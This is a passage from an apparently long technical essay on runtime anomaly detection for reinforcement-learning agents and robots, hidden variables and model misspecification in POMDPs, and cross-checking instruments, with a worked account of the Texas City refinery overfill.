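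PEDM had the best average AUROC across the nine anomalies, 0.874, but took an average of 272 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm. Its scores were usually higher in faulty flights than in normal ones, but they often stayed below the alarm threshold, which the researchers had set at the highest score in a separate set of normal data. The 334-step wait in the last row of the table means that the alarm never sounded. The detector based on summary statistics had a slightly lower average AUROC, 0.839, but an average wait of 49 steps.

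Detection also depends on the size of the fault. PEDM's AUROC was only 0.608 when the simulated movements were 15% too large, but 0.927 when they were 2.2 times their proper size.

Mittag and colleagues also found that the usual test, which compares the later part of a faulty flight with its earlier part, can make a detector look better than it is, because some scores rise towards the end of a flight even when nothing is wrong. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, distinguished the later part of fault-free flights from the earlier part with an AUROC of 0.812. The figures in the table avoid this problem by comparing each score with the score at the same step of a matching normal flight. With this change, the same detector's average AUROC across the nine anomalies fell from 0.901 to 0.539, barely above chance.

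### Predicting backwards as well as forwards

A large prediction error may mean that something abnormal has happened, or only that the event was hard to predict, as when a lander's leg first touches the ground. A follow-up study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), tested a possible remedy that drew on the physics of time reversal. It trained one model to predict the next state from the current one, and another to predict the current state from the next. If an event is hard to predict in both directions, subtracting one model's log-likelihood from the other's should cancel some of the difficulty and leave a clearer sign of an anomaly.

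The tests covered six simulated environments, including LunarLander, a walking humanoid and a simplified Breakout video game, with ten separately trained agents in each. The new detector had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors tested, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM.

But the backward model contributed nothing measurable. The researchers also built a version with only the forward model and everything else unchanged. That version's AUROC was 0.002 higher, which could easily be chance, and it raised the alarm about two steps sooner. They recommend this simpler version. Most of the improvement they could trace came from averaging the score over the last 20 steps, which added 0.040 to the AUROC at a middling level of severity. Including the action added 0.010, and adjusting for the normal score at each point in an episode added 0.009. They note that they would have credited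 the wrong mechanism without the forward-only control.

PEDM raised alarms much faster in this study, taking an average of 12.5 steps instead of 272. Here the researchers set the thresholds so that about 5% of normal steps would trigger an alarm. The anomalies in the main comparison were easier on the whole, so the threshold may not explain all of the difference. This setting would also produce many false alarms, about 25 steps' worth in a normal 500-step flight.

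### Anomalies that leave no trace

The 0.958 covers only four kinds of anomaly: noise, dropped readings, a shift in all the readings, and a stuck control. Before testing any detector, Mittag and colleagues screened nine anomalies in each environment, keeping an anomaly only if its effect on the agent's trajectory was measurable and grew in distinct steps as they made the anomaly more severe. Only these four passed in every environment. Late observations and the action-specific change, the two hardest anomalies in the earlier benchmark, each failed the screening in four of the six environments. Late observations passed on LunarLander and Breakout, but the new detector's AUROC for them there was about 0.68, no better than PEDM's in the earlier benchmark.

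Excluding anomalies that have no controllable effect makes sense when comparing detectors, because every detector would score 0.5 on an anomaly that changed nothing in the record. The earlier benchmark has no explicit rule like this but has the same limitation, since all nine of its anomalies either edit the recorded observations or change the motion that produces them. A high score on either benchmark is therefore evidence only about faults that change the record, and it doesn't show how often real hazards do so.

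As a check, the researchers ran the editing program with the severity set to zero and confirmed that the resulting record was identical to that of the normal flight. The same would be true in the missing case, such as a crack in the lander's leg that changed none of the eight readings before touchdown, so no detector that works from the record could respond to it.

### Familiar failures and harmless surprises

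Even a detector that measures novelty perfectly does not measure danger. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a neural network that sorts small photographs into categories such as cats, ships and trucks. The network is right 93.7% of the time on ordinary test images. When the researchers double the brightness, it is still right 80.4% of the time.

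Suppose we give this network 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 brightened ones, and add a perfect novelty detector that rejects every brightened image and accepts every ordinary one. The network makes about 63 errors on the ordinary images and 196 on the brightened ones. The detector catches the 196 errors but misses the 63, and it also rejects 804 correct answers, about four for every error it catches.

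It is unclear whether the brightened images should count as novel, because brightness varies continuously and someone has to choose where unfamiliar begins. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects the network's errors, which they can count directly. In their experiments, the monitor that was best at detecting novelty was not always the best at catching errors. Novelty does guarantee an error in one case, when the image shows something outside the categories the network was trained on. A network trained to recognize only cats and dogs, for example, will be wrong about a frog.

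Familiar inputs are not always safe, even when they come from the training data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown? (2024)* points out that classifiers usually get some of their own training examples wrong, so a detector that learns to treat all of those examples as normal will accept some inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues got better monitors by removing the misclassified examples before training the monitors.

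The meaning of an observation can also change while its appearance stays the same, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift. If a country changes the rule for a flashing amber light, the light looks the same, but a vehicle that follows the old rule may drive into crossing traffic. The stuck fuel gauge and the ambulance that a driving agent has no feature to represent are similar cases, since the readings stay familiar while the right action changes. Conversely, a street covered in confetti after a parade may be unlike anything in the training data but pose no danger.

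Broader training can remove a warning without fixing the sensor problem behind it. A vehicle trained in clear weather would get an alarm on every foggy road, with or without a stalled car. If its engineers then added thousands of foggy drives to the training data, fog would become familiar and the alarms would stop, but the lidar would be no better at detecting a stalled car than before.

A separate check on operating conditions would keep that warning. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study software that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. They recommend distinguishing between conditions the system was not designed for, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs on which the model is likely to fail. If a vehicle's designers set a minimum visibility of 100 metres, fog that reduces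 visibility below that breaks the limit even if the vehicle often saw such fog in training. This check requires someone to know that the limit matters and the vehicle to have a way to measure visibility. Dario and colleagues also acknowledge that some failures come from faults that cannot appear in the model's input.

### Predicting when a robot will fail

One response to false alarms is to require a second sign of trouble. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) describes FIPER, a method that does this for robots that learn tasks by imitating demonstrations. FIPER raises an alarm only if recent observations are unusual and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

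FIPER measures novelty with two neural networks. One has random weights that never change. The other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs, but only on observations from successful runs. The two networks give similar outputs on familiar observations and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, so FIPER uses the difference between their outputs as the novelty score.

To measure uncertainty, the method samples many possible plans from the policy for the same observation, divides space into small cells, and counts how many plans fall into each. It then calculates the entropy, which is low when the plans gather in a few cells and high when they spread over many. Simple variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may produce two very different sets of plans with little uncertainty about either.

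The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two with real robots, which folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair under a table. They set the alarm thresholds using conformal prediction, a calibration method that can limit false alarms under certain conditions. The calibration used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. To provoke failures, they changed conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the rope.

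The simulated runs are good evidence that novelty alone predicts failure poorly. In one task, a robot had to push a T-shaped block into place. It succeeded in 40% of runs under familiar conditions and in 29% of runs with an altered block. With 150 runs of each kind, a perfect novelty detector would have caught about 54% of the failures but also flagged about 42% of the successes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged, would have been 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing. FIPER's novelty score alone reached 0.55 on this task.

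Across all five tasks, novelty alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.67, uncertainty alone 0.74, and the two together 0.78. FIPER caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the maximum length of a run, but it also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. When the researchers let either sign alone trigger the alarm, with the same type of threshold, the method caught every failure but also raised an alarm in 95% of successful runs. That version might suit a robot whose failures could injure someone.

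Requiring both signs reduces false alarms from harmless surprises, but it makes failures harder to catch when the situation looks familiar. An agent that cannot register a hazard has no reason to be uncertain about it. If the road looks clear and familiar, all of the vehicle's plans will have it drive ahead, and neither of FIPER's scores will rise.

### When hidden hazards have side effects

Defenders of OOD detection can reply that this view is too pessimistic, because few hazards stay completely hidden. A fault that no sensor measures may still change something that a sensor does measure. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, for example, a lander's stuck engine control was itself invisible to the detectors, because the record they received contained the agent's commands, not what the engines did. But the lander soon drifted into positions it rarely reached in normal flight, and the density score detected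 this with an AUROC of 0.919.

In the pretzel task, which used a real robot, Römer and colleagues sometimes rotated the rope around its own axis, changing how it bent. The first camera images did not show this change. It became visible only after the robot had laid down one end and the rope sprang back towards its earlier shape. These rotations accounted for two of the ten failures in that task.

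There is also evidence that quite different faults leave similar traces. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses just two statistics for each reading: its average over a recent window, and how close its latest value is to the earlier ones. An older method calculates 794 statistics for each window. The simpler detector was on average about five percentage points more accurate than strong existing methods and used roughly one six-hundredth of the computation. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that many kinds of anomaly affect an agent's trajectory in a few simple ways.

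If they are right, an engineer may not need a special detector for every fault. But their result comes from anomalies that researchers introduced by disturbing the observations or the dynamics, so it can't show that hazards in general leave a trace. The reply is strongest for diagnosable failures that leave a trace early enough. The density score took an average of 45 steps to flag the stuck control, which might be soon enough high above the surface but far too late just before touchdown.

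A stalled car in fog has no effect on the approaching vehicle's motion until they collide. But it may make other drivers brake, and the vehicle might detect their brake lights through the fog before it could detect the car itself. An OOD detector would probably not flag the lights, because brake lights are among the most common sights on any road. The vehicle can use them as a clue only if it has learned what makes drivers brake.

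## Hidden variables inside and outside the agent's model

A hidden variable is a feature of the world that affects which action is right but is not in the agent's observations. One example is a stalled car that a self-driving vehicle can only infer from other drivers' brake lights. An agent can reason about a hidden variable that its model includes, but if the model leaves the variable out, the same reasoning can make the agent almost certain of something false.

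### Keeping a belief about what is hidden

The earlier model of the office robot is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Besides states, actions, observations and observation probabilities *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*), it includes *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the probability that action *a* moves the world from state *s* to state *s′*, and *R*(*s*, *a*), the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. If the agent could see the state itself, the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

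The agent's belief *b*(*s*) is the probability it gives to each state, based on everything it has observed and done. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it calculates a new belief:

*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × [sum over *s* of *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*)] ÷ *P*(*o* | *a*, *b*).

The sum predicts how the world has changed. *O* then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

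In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The agent can listen or open a door. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other gains 10. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which listening gives the correct side 70% of the time.

The tiger stays where it is, so the prediction step changes nothing. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, its belief in "left" becomes

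(0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7.

A second "left" raises *p*, the belief in "left", to 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, and a third raises it to about 0.93. Opening the right-hand door earns 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Opening that door therefore has a positive expected reward after three "lefts", but not after two. An agent that used only the latest sound would never have a belief above 0.7, where opening a door loses 23 points on average.

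### Space that no sensor has seen

Since the mid-1980s, roboticists have stored beliefs about a robot's surroundings in a map called an occupancy grid. The grid divides the area into cells and gives each cell a probability *p* of containing an object. The robot treats a cell as occupied if *p* is high, free if *p* is low, and unknown if *p* is in between.

Programs usually store the log-odds, *ℓ* = ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)], because each new reading *z* then requires only an addition:

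new *ℓ* = old *ℓ* + ln[*P*(*z* | occupied) ÷ *P*(*z* | free)].

Suppose a cell's probability of being occupied starts at *p* = 0.5, so its log-odds *ℓ* is 0, and a sensor fires 95% of the time if the cell is occupied and 5% of the time if it is free. Each detection adds ln 19, or about 2.94, to *ℓ*, and each silent reading subtracts the same amount. After two silent readings, *ℓ* is −5.89 and *p* is about 0.3%, so the robot can treat the cell as free.

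No laser pulse can reach a cell behind a parked van, so every reading is equally likely whether the cell is occupied or free. The ratio is therefore 1 and its logarithm is 0. After 1,000 scans, *ℓ* is still 0 and *p* is still 0.5, so the cell stays unknown on the map without any special rule for blocked views.

A detection followed by a silent reading also gives *ℓ* = 0, so the probability alone cannot distinguish a cell with contradictory readings from one that the sensor never reached. Counting the readings that reached each cell would separate the two. A basic grid also assumes that nothing moves, so a cell that was empty ten seconds ago stays marked as free even if someone has since walked into it. The full belief update avoids this because its prediction step allows for people moving while they are out of view.

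A vehicle can use such a map to slow down for a pedestrian it has never detected. Suppose someone could step out from behind a van 10 metres ahead. If the vehicle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, but only about 9 metres from 30. Suppose also that at one van in 1,000 someone steps out when the vehicle is this close, and that a collision is a loss of 10,000 units and slowing down a loss of 2. Keeping up speed then has an expected loss of 10 units, so the vehicle should slow down. If it planned only for the most likely situation, in which nobody is there, it would keep up its speed.

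The vehicle could also take a test action by steering outward to see past the van. If it can't, its decision depends on the 1 in 1,000 estimate, which has to come from experience. After passing a parked van, a vehicle can see whether anyone was behind it, and its engineers can use records of this to correct the estimate. They would have no such records for a hazard that never comes into view.

### When the model leaves the variable out

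If the vehicle's model has no variable for fog, the vehicle keeps using the clear-air figures for its obstacle sensor. Each silent reading in dense fog then lowers its estimate of the chance of an obstacle by a factor of about 19. After three silent readings, the vehicle puts the chance at about 1 in 6.9 million, while the true chance is still 1 in 1,000.

The sensor readings don't contradict the vehicle's belief that the road is empty. Its model predicts that the sensor will fire 5% of the time on an empty road, and in fog the sensor does fire 5% of the time. The vehicle would find its predictions accurate however long it checked them.

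Adding even a small chance of fog to the model changes the result substantially. Suppose the model includes a 1% chance that fog is blinding the sensor along the whole stretch. A long silence from the sensor could then mean an empty road or an obstacle in fog, so the estimated risk never falls below about 1 in 100,000, however long the silence lasts. If a pale camera image raises the chance of fog to 95%, the estimate never falls below about 1 in 1,050.

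Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of its possible settings matches the process that produced the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews what happens when someone applies Bayes' rule to such a model. As data accumulate, the belief usually concentrates on the setting *θ* whose predictions *p*(*y*; *θ*) are closest to the true distribution *g*(*y*), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

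KL(*g*, *p*) = sum over *y* of *g*(*y*) × ln[*g*(*y*) ÷ *p*(*y*; *θ*)].

The belief narrows around this closest wrong answer, so its width no longer reliably measures uncertainty. More data generally does not repair a bad model, though it does reduce the influence of a bad starting belief. In the fog example, the divergence for "no obstacle" is zero, so the wrong answer fits the readings perfectly.

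Jewson describes one remedy: raising the probability of the data to a power *w* below 1, so that each observation counts for less. With *w* = 0.5, a silent reading would lower the vehicle's log-odds by 1.47 instead of 2.94. The vehicle would still reach the same false certainty, but after twice as many readings.

A belief can become extreme even when the data favour neither option. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a choice between two equally bad models. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent believes it lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. In 1,000 flips, 516 heads would be an ordinary result, yet it would give odds of about 430,000 to 1 in favour of 60%. With 484 heads, the agent would be just as sure of 40%. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar behaviour in macroeconomics and neuroscience,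 where one model can receive nearly all the probability although other measures show little difference in fit.

An agent's actions can make the problem worse by determining which data it collects. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, describe a worker who doesn't realise that she is more likely to lose her job when new jobs are hard to find. Much of her searching therefore happens in bad times, so she becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low. Her belief fits the experience her behaviour produces as well as her model allows, and her behaviour is optimal given that belief, so she can stay in this position indefinitely.

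### Agents that know they may be missing something

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies agents that start with an incomplete model and know it may be incomplete. The agent has a special "explore" action that may reveal an action it did not know it could take. The paper defines *D*(*j*, *t*) as the probability that the *t*-th attempt to explore succeeds if *j* actions remain undiscovered and every earlier attempt has failed.

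Whether the agent can learn to act near-optimally depends on the sum *D*(1, 1) + *D*(1, 2) + *D*(1, 3) + …. If the sum is infinite, some algorithm can bring the agent's average reward as close as we like to the best achievable, with a probability as close to 1 as we like. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is sure to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this when a missing action could earn more than the known ones. The table shows the results for different discovery rates when one action is missing.

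| Chance that attempt *t* succeeds | Chance of finding nothing in *t* attempts | Attempts needed for a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 0.9 to the power *t* | 44 |
| 1 ÷ (*t* + 1) | 1 ÷ (*t* + 1) | 99 |
| 1 ÷ (*t* + 1)² | (*t* + 2) ÷ [2(*t* + 1)] | No number is enough |

In the last row, the chance of finding nothing never falls below one half. Halpern and colleagues show that this remains true even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much that action would earn. When the sum is infinite, learning takes polynomial time if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, but can take exponential time if it grows only as fast as the logarithm of that logarithm.

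These results are about unknown actions. Halpern and colleagues write that unknown states cause no major problems, because an agent that reaches a new state can use standard methods to decide what to do next. That assumes the agent can tell that the state is new. An agent that sees a street with an ambulance as an ordinary street doesn't know it has reached a new state. If we treat each look at the street as an attempt at discovery, every attempt has zero probability of success, so the probabilities sum to zero.

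*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) comes closer to the problem of a missing variable. Its agent cannot observe any variable it is unaware of, but an expert who knows the whole problem sometimes tells it that another action would have been better. For example, if the expert recommends drug A for one patient and drug B for another, and the agent's records of the two are identical, the agent infers that the patients must differ in some way it does not represent and asks how. The expert might answer that one of them carries a certain gene.

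Rewards can also reveal a variable missing from the agent's model. If two situations that look identical to the agent earn different rewards, it infers that it has overlooked a variable and asks which one. This inference is sound under Innes and Lascarides' assumption that the same state always earns the same reward. If rewards varied by chance, the agent would need many repetitions to distinguish a missing variable from random variation.

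In one test of the method, a robot that fetches coffee began aware of only one of the problem's six variables and one of its four actions, and it learned the best policy. The method also worked on a factory problem with 774,144 combinations of state and action. In both problems, agents that kept their earlier learning after each discovery improved faster than agents that started again. However, when the expert was more tolerant, the coffee robot remained unaware that it could fetch an umbrella, because its policy was already good enough that the expert did not correct it.

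The guarantee depends on an expert who is cooperative and never wrong. It also assumes that the agent can observe a variable once the expert has named it. That might be true of an ambulance in a camera image, but a smoke alarm could not measure carbon monoxide even after an expert named the gas. An agent that learned the name could at least request the right detector.

### Testing whether the past still matters

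An agent without an expert can look for statistical signs of a missing variable. Observations have the Markov property if the latest observation and action predict the next observation as well as the full history does. A hidden variable that persists over time often breaks this property, because older observations contain information about it that the latest one lacks.

In the tiger problem, suppose the agent has just heard the tiger on the left. The next sound will come from the left about 64% of the time if the sound before this one also came from the left, and 50% of the time if it came from the right. A statistical test can detect this difference without any information about the tiger.

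Shi and colleagues developed such a test. It predicts forwards and backwards from each observation and checks whether the errors in the two sets of predictions are related. They ran it on 50 to 200 tiger games at a time, each with 20 rounds of listening. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, the test detected a violation well over half the time in almost all settings. When they added the tiger's true position to the data, detections fell to about the permitted rate.

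They also applied the test to increasingly long stretches of history. In hourly records from six people with diabetes, the test found violations when the current state consisted of one, two or three hours of blood sugar, food, exercise and insulin data, but not when it consisted of four. The treatment policy with the highest estimated value also used four hours of history. If the test finds a violation at every length they try, they conclude that the process has a hidden state.

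A positive result does not identify the missing variable, since delayed readings or noise that lasts from one reading to the next can produce the same pattern. A negative result is even less informative about hidden hazards. If the tiger moved to a random door before every sound, earlier sounds would be useless for prediction and the Markov property would hold, but the tiger would be just as dangerous. The test would also miss a hazard that has no effect on any reading. Checking whether the past adds anything to the present requires a test of conditional independence, which *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as much harder to test than ordinary independence when the variables are continuous.

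*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) shows how unreliable a simpler method can be. The method predicts each observation from the one before, then scores how much two additional past observations reduce the remaining error. Mysore tested it on 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, adding noise that became more strongly correlated over time. The score rose as it should in seven combinations but fell in eight. In those eight, the first prediction model had already learned the pattern in the noise, so the additional observations did little to reduce the remaining error.

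The agent's behaviour affected the result too. In CartPole, a task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Mysore hid the velocities of the cart and the pole. The score was 0.42 with a trained policy but 0.002 with random actions. An engineer who tested with random actions would have concluded that almost nothing was missing.

### Hidden variables in cybersecurity research

Researchers often train agents as if nothing were hidden. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to cybersecurity. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and then resolved their disagreements. Hidden information is common in this field. An attacker may, for example, hold stolen passwords without the defender knowing.

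McFadden and colleagues found clear partial-observability problems in 20 papers and lesser ones in another 20. Only 8 of those 40 acknowledged the issue, without mitigating it. The remaining 26 papers either dealt with hidden information or studied a task where the problem did not arise. They warn that agents trained on incomplete information can develop blind spots that attackers could exploit, even if the agents' policies are optimal in simulation.

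A designer can also hide differences from an agent unnecessarily. One agent tests websites for a flaw that lets attackers run their own code on a page. Its original design used a single feature for several kinds of page element, including images and videos, so it could not tell some test inputs apart. Giving each kind its own value raised the average share of flaws found from 75.2% to 85.3%. With 20 runs of each version, the 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

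### What memory and larger models can fix

The usual remedy for partial observability is to give the agent memory, either by showing it several recent observations at once or by using a neural network that carries information forward. This works well when earlier observations contain information the latest one lacks. In Mysore's CartPole experiment, hiding the velocities cut a memoryless agent's average score from 500, the maximum, to 43. An agent that also received the two previous observations scored 500, because it could infer velocity from successive positions.

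*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo et al., 2025) compares three versions of the game Battleship. In the first, the player learns only whether the last shot hit. In the second, the player sees a record of every hit and miss. In the third, the player also sees the ships. A player with perfect memory can do as well in the first version as in the second, but memory cannot reveal ships that no shot has located.

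Tao and colleagues tested three learning methods with memory on a range of tasks. All three did better than agents without memory and worse than the benchmarks for agents with more information. In Battleship, the benchmark was a program that chose its shots using the best possible belief about where the ships were, without seeing them. The methods fell short there because they learned imperfectly, since the observations contained enough information to do better.

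Tao and colleagues also found that larger networks performed better on a simulated walking robot that received only velocities. Widening the network's layers from 32 to 64 units improved performance, and widening them again to 256 improved it further, but by less. They also found that a higher score does not always mean that an agent has recovered the missing information. In several tasks, agents with memory and partial information beat agents without memory that saw the full state, so the type of network must have helped in some other way.

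A larger model can also help if it has learned about a variable that the smaller one left out. A vehicle whose model includes the effect of fog on lidar will stop treating a lack of lidar detections as proof that the road is empty. But to find out whether a stalled car is there, it still needs an observation that the car's presence would change.

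## Checking instruments against each other and against physics

An agent can sometimes detect a fault that no single instrument reveals by comparing readings it already has. For example, if a car's fuel gauge is stuck at half full, the needle looks normal, but the odometer shows that the car has gone 300 kilometres since the needle last moved. If the car burns 7 litres per 100 kilometres, it has used about 21 litres, and the gauge should have dropped.

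Engineers call the difference between a reading and its predicted value a residual:

residual = reading − prediction.

The prediction can come from other instruments or from a physical law, and a monitor raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold. The right threshold depends on the ordinary errors in the reading and the prediction. Suppose the gauge's errors have a standard deviation of 3 litres, and the car's fuel consumption is uncertain by 10%. With a threshold of three standard deviations of the combined error, a working gauge will cause a false alarm in about 0.3% of checks, and a stuck one will reach the threshold after about 135 kilometres. Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations shortens that distance to about 90 kilometres but raises the false alarm rate to about 5%.

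The dynamics models that flagged faults in the simulated lander also used residuals, and a watermark exposes a replayed recording by making it produce large residuals.

### Finding a fault and locating it

If two thermometers in the same room differ by five degrees, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. A third thermometer usually settles the matter by agreeing with one of them. In general, *k* + 1 instruments that measure the same quantity can reveal up to *k* faults, because at least one instrument still works and will disagree with a faulty one. Locating the faults takes 2*k* + 1 instruments, so that the working ones outnumber the faulty ones even if all the faulty ones agree. (Satellite-navigation receivers apply the same idea to spare satellites, and can also bound the error that a fault might cause unnoticed.)

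A physical law can replace some of the spare instruments. Suppose a tank has two level gauges, A and B, with one flow meter on the inlet pipe and another on the outlet pipe. The volume of liquid changes by the inflow minus the outflow, so a monitor can predict the change in level from the flow readings. It can then run three checks.

| What is wrong | A against B | A against the flows | B against the flows |
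|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge A | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Gauge B | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| A flow meter, or the tank leaks | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Both gauges, by the same amount | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The pattern of failed checks identifies a single faulty gauge but doesn't distinguish a bad flow meter from a leak. The last two rows are identical, so a monitor that assumes only one fault at a time will attribute the failed checks to the flow meters when both gauges have failed together. If the flow meters are also wrong in a way that matches the gauges, every check passes.

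### An overfilled tower

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Operators were restarting a distillation tower, which separates a liquid into lighter and heavier parts, after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid rose to the top of the 52-metre tower, escaped through relief valves and a vent stack, and formed a cloud of vapour that caught fire.

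The tower's level gauge covered a span of only 1.5 metres, within the lowest 2.7 metres of the tower. It weighed a solid body hung in the liquid. As the level rises along the body, the liquid supports more of its weight, and the gauge converts this buoyancy into a percentage. Once the liquid covers the body, a further rise adds no buoyancy, and the reading depends only on the liquid's density.

Tests after the accident showed that the submerged gauge would read 100% in a liquid with 0.705 times the density of water. Buoyancy is proportional to density, so for a submerged gauge

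reading = 100% × relative density ÷ 0.705.

The hot liquid at the bottom of the tower had a relative density of about 0.55, which gives a reading of 78%, the same as the gauge showed shortly before the tower overflowed. The gauge was in effect measuring density, and its reading fell because the liquid was warming. The data sheet for calibrating it dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process, and technicians didn't normally receive such sheets anyway.

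The operator also expected the level to fall. In earlier startups it had usually dropped as the tower warmed up, and crews deliberately overfilled the tower at first because running out of liquid at the bottom could damage the furnace. The reading would therefore have looked normal whether the tower was working properly or filling to the top, so by itself it was weak evidence against overfilling.

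### What the flows revealed

The flow meters gave much better evidence. At 10:10 a.m., feed was entering the tower at 20,000 barrels a day, or about 132 cubic metres an hour. The tower was 3.8 metres across, so each metre of height held about 11.4 cubic metres. With nothing leaving, the level should have risen by about 11.6 metres an hour. The table starts from the gauge's reading when the feed resumed at 9:51 and assumes the same feed rate until liquid began to leave at 12:59 p.m.

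| Time | Gauge reading | Height according to the gauge | Height according to the flows | Actual height, as later calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:51 a.m. | 97% | 2.7 m | 2.7 m | About 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 19 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 26 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 36 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 39 m | 48 m |

The flow calculation underestimates the true height, mainly because it ignores the liquid's expansion as it warmed, but it is still far closer than the gauge reading. At this feed rate, the level would have crossed the gauge's span in about eight minutes, so a reading that stayed on the scale and drifted downwards was soon inconsistent with the flows.

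The operator had reasons to hesitate. The outlet flow meter wrongly showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving. He also didn't know that the night crew had already filled the pipes and heat exchangers, so he could have supposed that some of the missing liquid had gone into them. Even if he had therefore disregarded the first 132 cubic metres, more than a fifth of the tower's capacity, the flows would still have indicated overfilling by 10:51, about two and a half hours before the explosion at 1:20 p.m. If he had also believed the outlet meter, they would have done so by about 11:07, because the imbalance was large enough to show despite the meter's error.

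Nobody calculated the balance between the flow in and the flow out. The display showed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate it. The startup procedure didn't require the operator to calculate it or explain how. The operator was also near the end of a month of 12-hour shifts without a day off. When a distillation tower overfilled at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994, the control system hadn't calculated the balance either. British safety inspectors recommended adding summaries of this balance to control displays.

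A program that received the operator's readings and tracked the flow balance could have raised the alarm. But a flow balance can't replace a gauge over long periods, because small errors add up. If the inlet meter at Texas City had read 1% too high, the calculated level would have drifted upwards by about 12 centimetres an hour, and after 13 hours the error would have equalled the gauge's full 1.5-metre range. A program can use a working gauge to correct that drift and the flow balance to detect when the gauge has stopped working.

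### Backups that failed together

The tower had other level instruments. One alarm took its signal from the gauge and came on at 72%. It was on throughout the startup, but crews expected this because they routinely filled the tower past that point. A separate switch, with its own float-like sensor, should have sounded at about 78%, but worn, misaligned parts had jammed it. A sight glass for viewing the liquid directly had been too dirty to use for years.

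The night crew filled the tower until the gauge read 99%, well above the second alarm's setting, but the alarm didn't sound. This disagreement between the gauge and the alarm was evidence of a fault several hours before the feed resumed. The crew was unlikely to notice it, because nobody had told them at what level the second alarm should sound. The operator later took the alarm's silence as confirmation that the level had dropped.

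Reliability engineers call failures with a shared origin common-cause failures. Technicians could not repair the gauge while the tower was running because its isolation valves leaked. The same leak probably kept them from cleaning the sight glass, and leaking valves also prevented repairs to the separate alarm. Time pressure was a second shared cause. BP replaced the valves for the gauge and the sight glass during the maintenance shutdown, but supervisors then decided there was too little time to fix the gauge. A supervisor also stopped the technicians' checks of critical alarms because the unit was about to start.

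Adding alarms helps less when one cause can disable them all. Suppose each of two alarms misses a high level 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in 400 times. If a tenth of each alarm's failures come from a cause that disables both, both miss it about once in 140 times. With a third alarm, all three would miss it once in 8,000 times if their failures were independent, but about once in 200 if the shared cause disables the third alarm too. Most of the remaining risk comes from that shared cause, which more copies of the same alarm would not remove.

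Instruments that work on a different principle are more useful. A column of liquid exerts pressure in proportion to its height, so a sensor that measured the pressure difference between the top and bottom of the tower would have kept responding long after the level gauge was submerged. If the liquid had an average relative density of 0.6, the pressure difference due to its weight would have grown from about 16 kilopascals at a height of 2.7 metres to about 250 at 43 metres. The tower had no such sensor, and one would still have shared some causes of failure with the gauge, such as a rushed maintenance schedule.

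Tests can also miss a fault. The drum that received the tower's overflow had an alarm with a hole in its float. Technicians usually tested the alarm by pushing the float up with a rod, which showed that the switch worked but not that the float would rise in liquid. When the tower's pressure jumped at 1:14 p.m., the operator noticed that this alarm was silent and went on treating the problem as trapped gas.

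### A light that showed only a command

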